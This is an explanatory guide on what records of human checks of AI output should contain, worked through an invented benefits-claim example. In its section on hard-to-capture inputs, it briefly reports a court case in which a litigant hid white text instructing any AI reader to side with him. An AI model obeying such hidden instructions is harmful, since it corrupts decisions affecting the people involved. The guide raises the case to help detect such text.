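# What a record of checking AI output must contain

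## What a verification record is and what makes it defensible

Organisations use AI systems to summarise documents, estimate figures and recommend decisions, and often a person checks the result before anyone acts on it. A verification record documents one such check, from the input the system received to the action someone authorised. Its readers are mostly people who were not there, such as a tribunal hearing an appeal, an inspector, a manager handling a complaint or a colleague taking over the case.

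An invented example, which later sections fill in, illustrates what those readers need. A benefits office in the UK has a language model summarise a claimant's file of 14 documents and recommend a decision. The model recommends refusal. Its summary puts the claimant's monthly income at £2,340, against a limit of £1,900, but the payslip in the file shows £1,340. The summary also omits a letter about a dependent child. The one wrong digit puts the claimant £440 above the limit instead of £560 below it. Someone who read only the summary would see no sign of either error, and the refusal would follow from what they had read.

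Suppose a dispute arises months later, and an outsider has to find out whether and how anyone checked that summary. The office will probably have plenty of material on the claim and the model, but most of it was never meant to document a check.

### Logs, model documentation and approval stamps

A system log contains events that software records automatically, whether or not a person checked anything. For the benefits claim, it might hold the time of the request, the model version and the full text of the summary. A verification record can include all of that. But unless the software also tracks which documents people open, the log will look the same whether the caseworker spent twenty minutes reading the payslip or clicked through without opening it.

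Model documentation covers a different subject from a verification record. Developers publish model cards, which briefly describe what a model can do, how they tested it and where it falls short. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call such documents snapshots and propose adding a running ledger. It would record events such as a new version or a change of prompt, and who approved each one. In one of their scenarios, a health system uses a language model to draft visit notes, and follow-up on abnormal test results starts to slip. Investigators want to know which version was live, which the ledger would record, and how often clinicians accepted drafts with hardly any edits. Comparing the drafts with the final notes would give that rate, but it would not distinguish clinicians who read a draft and agreed with it from those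 who never read it.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, separates records about an AI tool from records about its use in a particular audit. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) lets a firm keep most of its material on a tool in one central place, covering what the tool does, how the firm developed it and why the firm trusts it. The file for each audit then holds the version, the data or prompts that the team put in, and how the team used the output. Under the guidance, the file may need less about the tool if a team uses a language model for research and checks everything back to the cited sources, because the checking makes the tool's involvement matter less. More evidence about the tool seems unlikely to reduce the need for checking in the same way, because the summariser's average accuracy would not settle whether £2,340 is the right figure for this claimant.

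The approval stamp is the closest thing to a verification record and the easiest to mistake for one. It may be a ticked box, initials, or the words "reviewed and approved" with a name and a date. Audit staff have their own version, a list of steps called a program, and they initial each step as they finish it. In 2004 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US public companies, considered how much such a list should count for. In the appendix that explains *AS 1215*, its standard on audit documentation, the Board accepts the initialled list as limited evidence that staff did the work, but says that a firm should generally not rely on the list alone and that working papers should support the initials. A stamp on the benefits claim would have the same weakness, because it would show that somebody was willing to put their name to the summary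 but not what they had compared with what.

### The five parts

A verification record fills that gap with five parts.

- The input is the material that the AI system worked from, which the record keeps together with the output that came back.
- The reviewer is the person who compared the output with the criteria, and the record needs some evidence that the comparison took place.
- The criteria are the properties that the output had to have, each with the evidence to check it against and a rule for passing.
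- The discrepancies are the differences between the output and what the criteria require, each with its resolution: what someone did about it, and on what evidence.
- The authorised action is the specific use or step that the approver permitted, with its limits; the approver, who has the authority to permit it, may also be the reviewer.

People who keep records usually include the input and the reviewer's name. The reasons for including the other parts need a little more explanation.

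Criteria matter because "passed" has no meaning without them. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research results that AI systems produce, states that a passing check certifies the artefact that someone checked, not the claim that its author made. In the benefits summary example, a reviewer could test whether the recommendation follows from the summary, and it would pass because £2,340 is more than £1,900. A record containing only the word "verified" would be true of that check but would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the income was right.

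The action needs its own entry because good output can still do harm when used for the wrong purpose. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) lists the risk of deficient output separately from the risk that someone misuses sound output. A corrected summary of the benefits file may be fit for deciding this claim but unfit for a fraud inquiry, where other facts matter. An approver who writes only "approved" has not recorded which of those uses the approval covers.

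An outsider will probably look for discrepancies first. If the record for the benefits claim lists none, either the summary was accurate or the reviewer missed two errors, and the outsider will have to check the summary against the 14 documents to find out which.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes a record with similar parts for accountants who use a language model. It contains the accountant's independent estimate, the model's output with links to its sources, the results of a structured check, and a signed conclusion explaining which advice the accountant accepted and which they rejected. The independent estimate is an extra part, and the paper acknowledges that a wrong first guess can become an anchor. Nobody has yet shown that accountants judge better with this record. Huang, Xiao and Wang tested only some properties of the software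 and how consistently two people sorted 20 made-up cases, and they don't claim to have shown more.

### The reconstruction test

A verification record is defensible when a competent outsider could use it to reconstruct and judge the check without asking the people who did it. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* already holds auditors to a similar rule. The audit file must show that the work was done, who did it and when they finished, and who reviewed it and when. It must also contain enough detail for an experienced auditor "having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, their timing and extent, the evidence and the conclusions. This test already applies, though amendments to two other paragraphs of AS 1215 take effect on 15 December 2026.

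The PCAOB took the idea from government auditing. Auditors from the US General Accounting Office had long reviewed audits in which they had taken no part, so they needed files that an outsider could understand. When the PCAOB proposed the same for company audits, some commenters objected that only a partner with many years of experience could follow all the work in a file. The Board required less, defining an experienced auditor as someone who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry and its accounting issues. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be someone who knows the benefit rules and can read a payslip, but has never seen this claim.

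The phrase "without asking" partly reflects how the Board treats missing documentation. Its first draft borrowed a provision from California law that would have created a rebuttable presumption that undocumented work had not been done. Commenters worried about how courts would treat this, and the Board dropped the phrase "rebuttable presumption" but kept most of the substance. An auditor whose file is incomplete must produce other persuasive evidence. An oral explanation alone does not count, though it may clarify written evidence. The appendix also gives staff turnover as a reason.

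Commenters also complained that auditors would have to record every conversation and passing thought. The Board replied that auditors need not document each conversation or interim conclusion. They must document a final conclusion for every procedure, unless it is plain from the results, and keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusions. How much detail a matter needs depends, among other things, on the risk of a material error and how much judgement the work took. So a defensible record of AI checks can be short. A line reading "income: summary £2,340, payslip £1,340, corrected" would be more useful to an outsider than a page describing the review process.

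The test applies to AI output for much the same reasons that the PCAOB adopted it. The reviewer may have left, or may have checked too many summaries since to remember this one. AI output also differs in that nobody can usefully question the model. Asking it why the summary gave the income as £2,340 would produce new text, not a recollection of the earlier run, and the office may have changed versions since. The reviewer's notes from the time are therefore often the only account left.

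The FRC, which regulates auditing, says audit teams may leave a drafting tool or chatbot out of the audit file if an experienced auditor would not need to know about it to understand the basis for the audit report or the significant matters that came up.

Outside auditing, the test applies only by analogy and binds nobody. AS 1215 covers audits and related reviews under PCAOB standards, not the work of a benefits office, a hospital or a bank's lending desk. The FRC describes its 2025 guidance as not prescriptive, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the March 2026 guidance creates no new auditing standards. The volume of work also differs. An audit team builds one file over weeks to support one opinion, whereas a caseworker may get through dozens of summaries in a day, and a full audit file for each would take more work than reading the documents without AI. The parts of the test that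 transfer best are the question the outsider has to be able to answer and the principle that records should be more detailed when the risk is higher.

The test is also whether an outsider can reconstruct the check, not whether the check was correct. Suppose a record reads, "Compared the recommendation with the income in the model's summary; they agree." An outsider could reconstruct that check and see that it was worthless, because it relied on the model's own summary. The record still succeeds, because a reader who can see that a check was bad can correct it. With only a stamp of approval, the reader couldn't tell it from a good check.

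### What statutes list

The EU's AI Act contains the nearest thing to a statutory list of minimum fields. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires all high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Its third paragraph sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database.

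| Point of Article 12(3) | What the log must hold | What an outsider could learn about the check |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Start and end date and time of each use | When the system ran, but not how long anyone spent checking |
| (b) | The reference database that the system compared the input with | Where a match came from, but not what the human verifiers looked at |
| (c) | The input data that led to a match | The input behind positive results only; this point does not cover a search that wrongly found nobody |
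| (d) | The identity of the people who took part in verifying the results | Who checked, but not what they found |

Article 12 does not list criteria, discrepancies or the authorised action. An organisation could satisfy every point and still have no record of whether its verifiers agreed with the match or what anyone did next. This is partly because Article 12 specifies what the software must be able to log, so even the names in point (d) are a field in a system log.

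The list does not apply yet either. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for this class of system and did not change the wording of Article 12. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

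California already has a shorter list in law, and it is closer to the benefits example because it concerns text that an AI system drafts. Section 13663 of the California Penal Code covers police reports that software writes from camera footage or an officer's dictation. Each agency must have a policy requiring the report to name the AI program and carry the officer's signature, verifying that the officer reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage that went into it. In the California Senate's press release on the bill, the head of the state's public defenders' association argues that police narratives, including their errors, too often become the default truth.

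That gives an outsider the input, the name of the reviewer and the unedited output. The outsider can compare the draft with the signed report to see what the officer changed. The statute does not require the officer to give reasons for the changes. Its only criterion is "true and correct", and it does not specify what the officer must check the text against, so an officer who watched the footage again would sign the same sentence as one who relied on memory.

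No general standard specifies what a verification record must contain. Technical logging standards cover what software records, retention rules cover how long to keep it, and the UK data-protection regulator's guidance on automated decisions is still a draft. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that individual sectors could define a minimum set of evidence. Until they do, an organisation like the benefits office has to set its own minimum, using fields required by any binding rules that apply and justifying the rest as good practice.

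## The input and the output as received

Anyone judging the check on the benefits summary will need to see what the model received and what it sent back. The input part of the record holds both, as they were before anyone corrected or reformatted them. It has eight fields, and if one is left out, some question about the run usually can't be answered later.

### Eight fields and the questions they answer

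The user's prompt is whatever the caseworker typed or picked from a menu. If the record leaves it out, an outsider cannot tell whether the caseworker asked the model for a recommendation or for a list of grounds for refusing, because both requests could produce much the same text.

Most workplace tools add instructions that the user never sees. Developers call these the system prompt, or a template if the software fills in gaps such as the claim number. If the office's template covers income and savings but not children, that would explain why the summary left out the child, and the same omission could have happened in every claim that went through the template. If the template does cover children, the office has to look elsewhere for the cause. The record needs the template's version as well as its name, since somebody may well have edited it before the dispute reaches a tribunal.

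The documents field covers the files that the user attached and any passages that the software retrieved by itself, for instance from a benefits manual. The record has to hold the extracted text alongside the original files, not just a list of file names, because software often converts files to text before the model reads them, and it can misread a scan or skip a page. Suppose a payslip shows £1,340 but the output gives £2,340. If the extracted text has £2,340, the conversion went wrong, and other payslips may have the same problem. If it has £1,340, the model introduced the error.

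With the model's name and version, the office can find the other affected claims when a version turns out to be faulty. The name in the request may not identify the version, because vendors offer aliases such as "latest" that point to whichever version is current. The experiments behind *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used such an alias, and the main runs did not log which version answered. A separate test on the same day did log it, and one version answered all 2,250 requests. The same version probably answered the requests in the main runs, but this can't be confirmed.

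The record should also name the route (the service through which the office reaches the model). *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) compares two routes to the same model, with identical prompts and the software always choosing the most likely next word. The verdicts differed on 62 of 279 cases.

Settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the maximum length of the reply. If the summary reached that maximum before it got to the letter about the child, the office could fix the problem by raising the limit, but only if someone can see what the limit was.

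Some models can also call tools, such as a search or a database lookup. The £1,900 income limit does not appear in any of the claimant's documents, so it must have come from somewhere else. If the record holds each tool request and its result, an outsider can see whether a lookup returned an outdated limit or the model misquoted a current one.

The time of the run shows which benefit rates were in force and whether a document that arrived that day was already in the file.

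The last field is the output before anyone edited it. If the caseworker types £1,340 over £2,340 and saves the summary, the file will contain a correct summary and no trace of the error. Nobody could then tell what the system got wrong, what the caseworker changed, or how often the system makes such mistakes. California requires police agencies to keep the first draft of an AI-written report, which preserves the same evidence.

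### Why running the prompt again cannot replace the record

If an office keeps only the prompt and the documents, and regenerates the output when a dispute arises, it will probably get a different summary, and sometimes a different recommendation.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) measured this on a task similar to the caseworker's. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged whether public documents about blood glucose meters met requirements from US regulatory guidance. Suzuki tested each model through two routes, making 14 deployments. Each deployment received 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days, and the request for a given prompt was identical every time. Each answer consisted of a label (satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine), a reason and quoted evidence.

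Twelve of the 14 deployments changed the label on at least one prompt. Within a single day, a deployment changed its label on anywhere from 0 to 18 of the 70 prompts. The cited evidence varied more than the label. One deployment of Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23, so a rerun can give the same label while citing passages that the reviewer never saw. Two deployments gave steady labels within each day but changed one or two of them overnight, although the model's identifier stayed the same.

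Suzuki requested a temperature of 0, which is supposed to remove chance from the wording, but most deployments either rejected the setting (eight) or ignored it (four). The one model that accepted it still changed its label on 4 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's service, though on none through Amazon's. The study therefore mostly measures what a paying customer gets, not what a model does under ideal conditions. It does not measure whether the answers were right, and five runs are too few to show that any deployment is stable.

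Answers can vary even at temperature 0 because servers process requests in batches. Rounding differs slightly depending on which requests share a batch, and this can change which word the model chooses. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. With software that removes the effect of batching, all 1,000 were identical.

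*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports that two runs of the same model agreed less than two human experts did. The model extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments twice, with the same prompts, version, temperature and seed (a number meant to fix the random choices). On a scale where 100 means that two lists match, the two runs scored 78.3 and the two experts scored 88.1. The gap was wider for citations, where the runs scored 73.2 and the experts 97.1.

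An organisation that controls the whole system can repeat an output exactly. Suzuki also built a system on the company's own hardware, and it reproduced all 776 of its assessments to the last character, including after interruptions and on another day. Nobody outside the company has repeated this yet. On a different model of graphics processor, 34 of the 776 labels changed. An office that rents its model from a vendor does not control the hardware. Vendors also retire models at a few months' notice, as Suzuki points out, whereas EU rules require manufacturers to keep the technical documents for a medical device for at least ten years.

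The retrieved material changes too. When someone revises the benefits manual, the same search finds new text. The search can also return different passages from unchanged documents. When Suzuki rebuilt an identical index in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, the results changed for 3 of 33 queries.

### What the FRC puts on the audit file

The FRC's 2025 guidance comes close to listing these fields, at least for tools that carry out audit procedures. Under the guidance, the audit file records the tool's version, the data or prompts, how the team used the output, any configuration or modification by the team, and how the team made sure that the input data were complete and accurate.

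The firm's central documents include a history of when it approved and retired each version. The more widely the firm uses a tool, the more of the material the FRC expects these documents to hold. Individual records can even omit the version number if the firm's controls block every version except the latest approved one. An outsider would then have to work out the version from the date of the run and the central history, and couldn't do so if the date were missing. The benefits office could use this arrangement for its template by storing the text of each version once and citing the version number in each record.

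The guidance calls for an account of how the team used the output, but not separately for the output itself. For the benefits claim, the team might write "summary used after correcting income", but a tribunal would still want to see the summary with £2,340 in it.

If a team runs a tool several times, the FRC leaves it to professional judgement whether to document key aspects of every run or only of the final one. That seems reasonable when someone reruns a prompt to fix the layout, but it is riskier when the runs disagree. On one of Suzuki's prompts, five runs on the same day produced one "satisfied", one "not satisfied" and three "cannot determine". Someone who wanted a pass could have kept the "satisfied" answer and deleted the other four, and the file would have looked the same as one for a single run.

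*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) treats the number of runs, the model version and the settings as core items to report. Text takes little space, so an office could always record the number of runs, keep all the outputs when they differ on something that affects the decision, and mark the one it used. No rule requires these steps, but without them a reader of the record cannot rule out that someone picked the answer they liked.

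### Inputs that are harder to capture

In a long conversation, the model's answer also depends on earlier messages. If a caseworker wrote "assume the income figure is right" ten messages before the final summary, the model may not have questioned that figure. The record therefore needs the whole conversation up to and including the reply that the caseworker used, with that reply marked. It should be taken from the software rather than the screen, because some applications shorten or drop older messages before sending the conversation to the model, and the screen may show text that the model never received.

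Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, calling tools and acting on the results, and a single task can involve hundreds of model calls. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an auditor needs the starting state, the files and outside systems involved, the final check and the result the organisation accepted, but does not need to be able to repeat every step exactly. For an agent that writes software, the record would include the version of the requirements, the state of the code beforehand, the changes, the tool calls and the test results.

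That seems right for judging the accepted result, although it would leave out most of the agent's intermediate text. A wrong figure can enter at any step, so the results of tool calls are probably the last thing to cut. The question of who may approve an agent's individual steps belongs under the authorised action.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a working tool for safety analysis that keeps such a record. Each run produces one file with the tool's version, the model, the temperature, the seed and digital fingerprints of the inputs. The tool also adds a line to a second file for every model call. By default, the second file holds only fingerprints of the prompts and responses. An office could use a fingerprint to confirm that a stored text is the original, but not to recover a lost text, so if it copied this default it would have to store the texts somewhere else.

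Vendors often hide the system prompt, and some update their products continuously without version numbers. The FRC accepts that a firm may be unable to get everything from a third party. It expects the firm to document which versions the vendor supports and whether, how and when the vendor will update the tool. If there are no version numbers, it expects the firm to document how it makes sure that the tool remains suitable. In the record of a single check, the office can write "not disclosed by vendor" rather than leave the field blank, which could also mean that someone forgot to fill it in. The product name, the route and the exact time are then the best available substitute for a version number, since the office can later compare them with whatever the vendor has published about its updates.

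Files can also contain text that software reads and people do not see. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes Elliott v New York Bariatric Group, in which a litigant without a lawyer put tiny white text on a white background in his court filings. Most of it consisted of instructions for any AI system reading the document to agree with him. The Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the case, so the trick had no effect. In an office that does use AI, a reviewer could read every page of such a file and still miss the instruction that produced the recommendation. Keeping the extracted text solves part of this problem, because anyone who compares it with the visible page will find the extra words.

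### What software can log by itself

Software can be set up to fill in most of these fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, publishes a list of fields for calls to generative AI models. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which deals with the problem of aliases. It also covers the temperature, the seed, the length limit, the reason the model stopped writing and an identifier for the conversation. The project's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to agents. OpenTelemetry still lists the model-call fields as "Development", so they may change.

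A verification record needs more than the default settings capture. The messages sent to the model, the messages that came back, the system instructions and the descriptions of available tools are all "opt-in", so a log can follow the conventions and contain none of them. With the defaults, the log for the benefits claim would show which model answered and how long the reply was, but neither £2,340 nor £1,340. OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to include personal data, which is a good reason to be careful about who can read them and how long the office keeps them. The list for a model call also has no field for the template version, so the office would have to add one.

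Two standards under development cover logging more generally. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and EN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international text supplies the technical content and the European text connects it to the AI Act. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that EN 18229-1 was out for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the international standard to 2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. *prEN 18229-1*, the draft from the European standards committee CEN, dates from May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the finished standard on 30 May 2027.

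The draft international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), allows logs to include inputs, outputs, decisions and notes that people add by hand, but it does not require software to keep every input and output. Organisations choose which events to log according to risk, and log inputs and outputs as often as managing that risk requires. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, shows that the draft's list of information to log is mostly about errors: error codes, severity, failed operations and attempts to recover. The benefits summary would produce no such entry, because the model received a request and returned fluent text on time, with no error that the software could detect.

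EN 18229-1 has a different purpose. The draft, which covers the AI Act's logging duty, defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system can meet that test and still give the wrong income for one claimant. Both standards should make it easier to obtain the time, the version and the tool calls, but an office that wants the full text of inputs and outputs will have to ask for it.

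### The input part of the benefits record

The table fills in the fields for the invented claim. The last column shows where each entry would come from.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | "Summarise this file and recommend a decision." | Log, with message content switched on |
| System prompt | Template "claim summary", version 3.2, which asks for income, savings and everyone in the household | Office's central list of templates |
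| Documents | All 14 files as received, with the extracted text. Payslip: the text reads £1,340. Letter about the child: a scan from which the software extracted no text | Case system and text-extraction software |
| Model | Requested: the vendor's "latest" alias. Answered: the version of 3 August 2026. Route: a cloud provider | Log; the office adds the route if the log lacks it |
| Settings | Temperature 0; the reply ended before reaching the length limit | Log |
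| Tools | One lookup of benefit rates, which returned a monthly limit of £1,900 | Log |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42, UK time | Log |
| Output | Full unedited text: income £2,340, no mention of a child, refusal recommended | Log, with message content switched on |
| Number of runs | One | Log, confirmed by the caseworker |

These entries let an outsider see that the two errors in the summary have different causes. The model misstated the income, which it had received correctly, but it missed the child because it never received the letter. A better model or a second run would also have missed the child unless someone fixed the scan. The office can now search its other claims for files from which the software extracted no text.

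## The reviewer, and evidence that the review took place

The record has to identify the person who compared the summary with the file and include evidence that the comparison took place. Someone who has only the prompt, the 14 documents and the unedited summary can work out what the model got wrong, but not whether anyone at the benefits office noticed before the decision went out.

### Fields about the reviewer

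Suppose one caseworker runs the prompt and a colleague checks the result. The entries might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Helen Marsh | Find her other reviews if this one turns out to be poor |
| Role | Decision officer | See whether checking claims is part of her job |
| Competence for this task | Trained on the income and household rules in March 2026; no training on self-employed accounts | Judge whether she could have recognised the errors |
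| Independence | Did not write the prompt or the template | Rule out that she was checking her own work |
| Material open | The summary and all 14 original files, including the scanned letter | See whether she had the evidence in front of her |
| Automated checks | None | Tell a check that nobody ran from a field that somebody forgot |
| Start and end | 14 September 2026, 14:05 to 14:31 | Compare the time with the amount of reading |
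| Signature | Signed at 14:31 for the original summary and the corrected one, each with its digital fingerprint | Confirm which text she checked |

The name has to be a person's, because "checked by Claims Team B" doesn't let an outsider trace who did the work. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, expects organisations to have a process for redoing or overturning decisions, for example if a reviewer turns out to be "rogue". An organisation can only do that if it can list everything that reviewer signed.

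The ICO also expects reviewers to have appropriate qualifications and training, and a manageable caseload. A job title does not show any of this for a particular check. An officer who has read payslips for ten years may never have seen a self-employed claimant's accounts, so the competence entry should describe the specific task. The record should state separately, with the authorised action, whether Marsh also has the authority to approve the decision.

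The ICO mostly uses "independence" to mean that reviewers can challenge a decision and influence senior staff. It also matters that the reviewer is independent of whoever wrote the prompt, because a caseworker who asked the model for grounds for refusing a claim will probably not be surprised when it recommends refusal. Small offices often have no second person to spare. In that case, the entry should read "same person wrote the prompt" so that an outsider can take this into account.

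The signature has to identify the exact text because the text can change after the review. Hopkins describes JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes, in which a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected draft. A digital fingerprint changes if any character in the text changes, so the office can compare the fingerprint of the outgoing document with the one Marsh signed.

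### When a second model does some of the checking

Some offices may use another AI model to check the output, for instance by comparing every figure in a summary with the documents. The record should list that model as a tool under "automated checks" and still name a human reviewer, because nobody can hold a model responsible for an error it missed, and the model has no authority to stop a decision.

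The entry should give the checker's name and version, what the office asked it to check, what it received, what it flagged and how often it is wrong. Suppose the office tested its checker on 200 old summaries, 40 of which contained a wrong figure. The checker missed 6 of the 40 (15%) and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 160 (5%). Of the 158 summaries it passed, about 4% were wrong. The record should also give the date of the test and the kind of summary used, because the rates may not hold for a newer version or for handwritten documents. If nobody has tested the checker, the entry should read "error rate not measured".

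A low error rate is less reassuring when both models depend on the same faulty input. On the benefits claim, a checker working from the same extracted text would probably have flagged £2,340 but missed the child, because it would not have received the letter either. The two models' agreement about the household would then have looked like confirmation.

### Names that are false or empty

A record can falsely name a real person as the reviewer. In Arbuckle v Tanner, a father representing himself appealed against a parenting and child support order in Nova Scotia. The court's rules required a trial transcript from a certified court reporter, and he filed a certificate saying he had ordered one. Mach reports in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI* (2026) that he had instead prepared the material with several AI tools. The transcripts carried a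 real transcriber's name, registration number and signature.

After the mother's lawyer noticed that the transcript was incomplete, the court let the father file another. According to Gardiner Roberts' *Litigant’s Misuse Of AI Significantly Contributes To Dismissal Of His Unperfected Appeal* (2026), she then ordered her own transcript from a different service and found 39 discrepancies, including testimony the witness had never given and whole exchanges that were missing. She telephoned the transcriber, who said she had neither prepared nor certified the father's version. He had cited it 24 times in his written argument.

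The father claimed that, without his knowledge, the AI had copied the certification from a genuine transcript on his computer. Justice Robin Gogan said his reasons for carrying on were immaterial and dismissed the appeal on 12 August 2026. In a passage quoted in LIANS's *AI assisted court materials and self reps*, she described his conduct as "non-compliance well disguised as compliance" and observed that, without diligent counsel, the appeal could have gone ahead on an inaccurate record.

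If the reviewer's signature is just text at the bottom of the document, the drafting software can generate it too. An office can guard against this fairly easily by requiring reviewers to enter their name and signature through their own login, in a field that the drafting software cannot write to.

In other cases the name is genuine but the check behind it is doubtful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* (2026) reproduces part of an Indiana appeal ruling, Williams v State, about an official trial transcript. The transcript attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court, and it attributed to the bailiff an objection that presumably came from the defendant. Because of the types of errors, the judges thought generative AI may have helped produce the transcript, though they did not establish this. Indiana's rules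 require the court reporter to certify that a transcript is correct. A draft bill in Minnesota, the *MN Human Oversight bill draft*, would define human oversight of AI transcripts as "active review, verification, and certification", so a certificate without a review would not count.

### The Cigna claim reviews

The best-known dispute about signing without review concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), picks out claims in which the diagnosis code or other details do not meet the coverage policy for the treatment. Medical directors, who are doctors employed by Cigna, then sign the denials. PxDx is not a language model, and Cigna (2025) denies in its answer to the lawsuit that it is even an "algorithm". But an AI summary raises the same question of whether the person who signed had reviewed anything.

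*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reports that, according to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through the PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A letter refusing to pay for one patient's $350 blood test carried the signature of a doctor who, according to the records, denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

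In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the average inaccurate and argues that medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. Even if the average is wrong, the 60,000 denials raise a similar doubt, because spending one minute on each would take 1,000 hours and a 31-day month has only 744.

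The US District Court for the Eastern District of California has not decided who is right. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge had to take most of the patients' allegations as true, so the 1.2 seconds remains an allegation. Cigna's plan requires a medical director to decide whether treatment is necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Three of the six named patients lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna's files held no PxDx denial letter for them and they had no evidence to the contrary.

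The case has not yet gone to trial, which the court's existing schedule sets for 30 November 2027. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and a similar class action is under way in Connecticut. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the California court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, as Hoff reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, arguments on that request would run until March 2027. A reliable record of which files each doctor opened and when would probably settle much of the factual dispute.

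Under article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, even if someone nominally reviewed it. In a recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review every score concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, so the employer has to apply extra safeguards. Other candidates in the same process may have had a proper review, so evidence of review has to come from each case rather than from a policy or training course.

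### Automation bias

Reviewers who intend to check can still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking. Marsh might accept £2,340 because it appears in a fluent benefits summary, which psychologists call an error of commission. She might also fail to look for a child because the summary doesn't mention one, which they call an error of omission.

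Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured errors of omission with 80 students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to point out an event. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. Both groups could see the instruments. The participants were not pilots, and the aid was far simpler than a language model, but the study has a comparison group that worked without an aid, which many later experiments lack.

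In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale and showed them a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A good entry in the competence field therefore cannot replace evidence of the review itself.

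In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, all the advice was sound. For the other half, it contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training evidently did not remove the problem. The trial was small, used written cases, and did not measure how the same doctors would have done without AI.

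### Time, first judgements and written reasons

Given these results, an outsider has good reason to ask for more than the reviewer's name. The time spent is the easiest evidence to collect. It works best for ruling out a review, because nobody can read 14 documents in 40 seconds, but it is much weaker proof that a review happened, since Marsh could open the files at 14:05 and leave her desk. A list of the files she opened, and when, reduces that doubt. Time per case also means little if a reviewer signs cases in batches, so the record should include how many she signed together.

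A stronger method is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Marsh could read the payslip and the letter, enter "income £1,340, one child", and only then open the summary. The software would save her entry with the time, so nobody could fill it in afterwards. If she changed the income figure to £2,340 without giving a reason, an outsider could see that the summary had probably swayed her.

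If Marsh did this for every fact, it would take so long that the office might as well do without the summary. The office could limit the step to the two or three facts that decide the claim. The risk of anchoring that Huang and colleagues acknowledge would remain, but the record would contain both judgements and show which one the reviewer kept.

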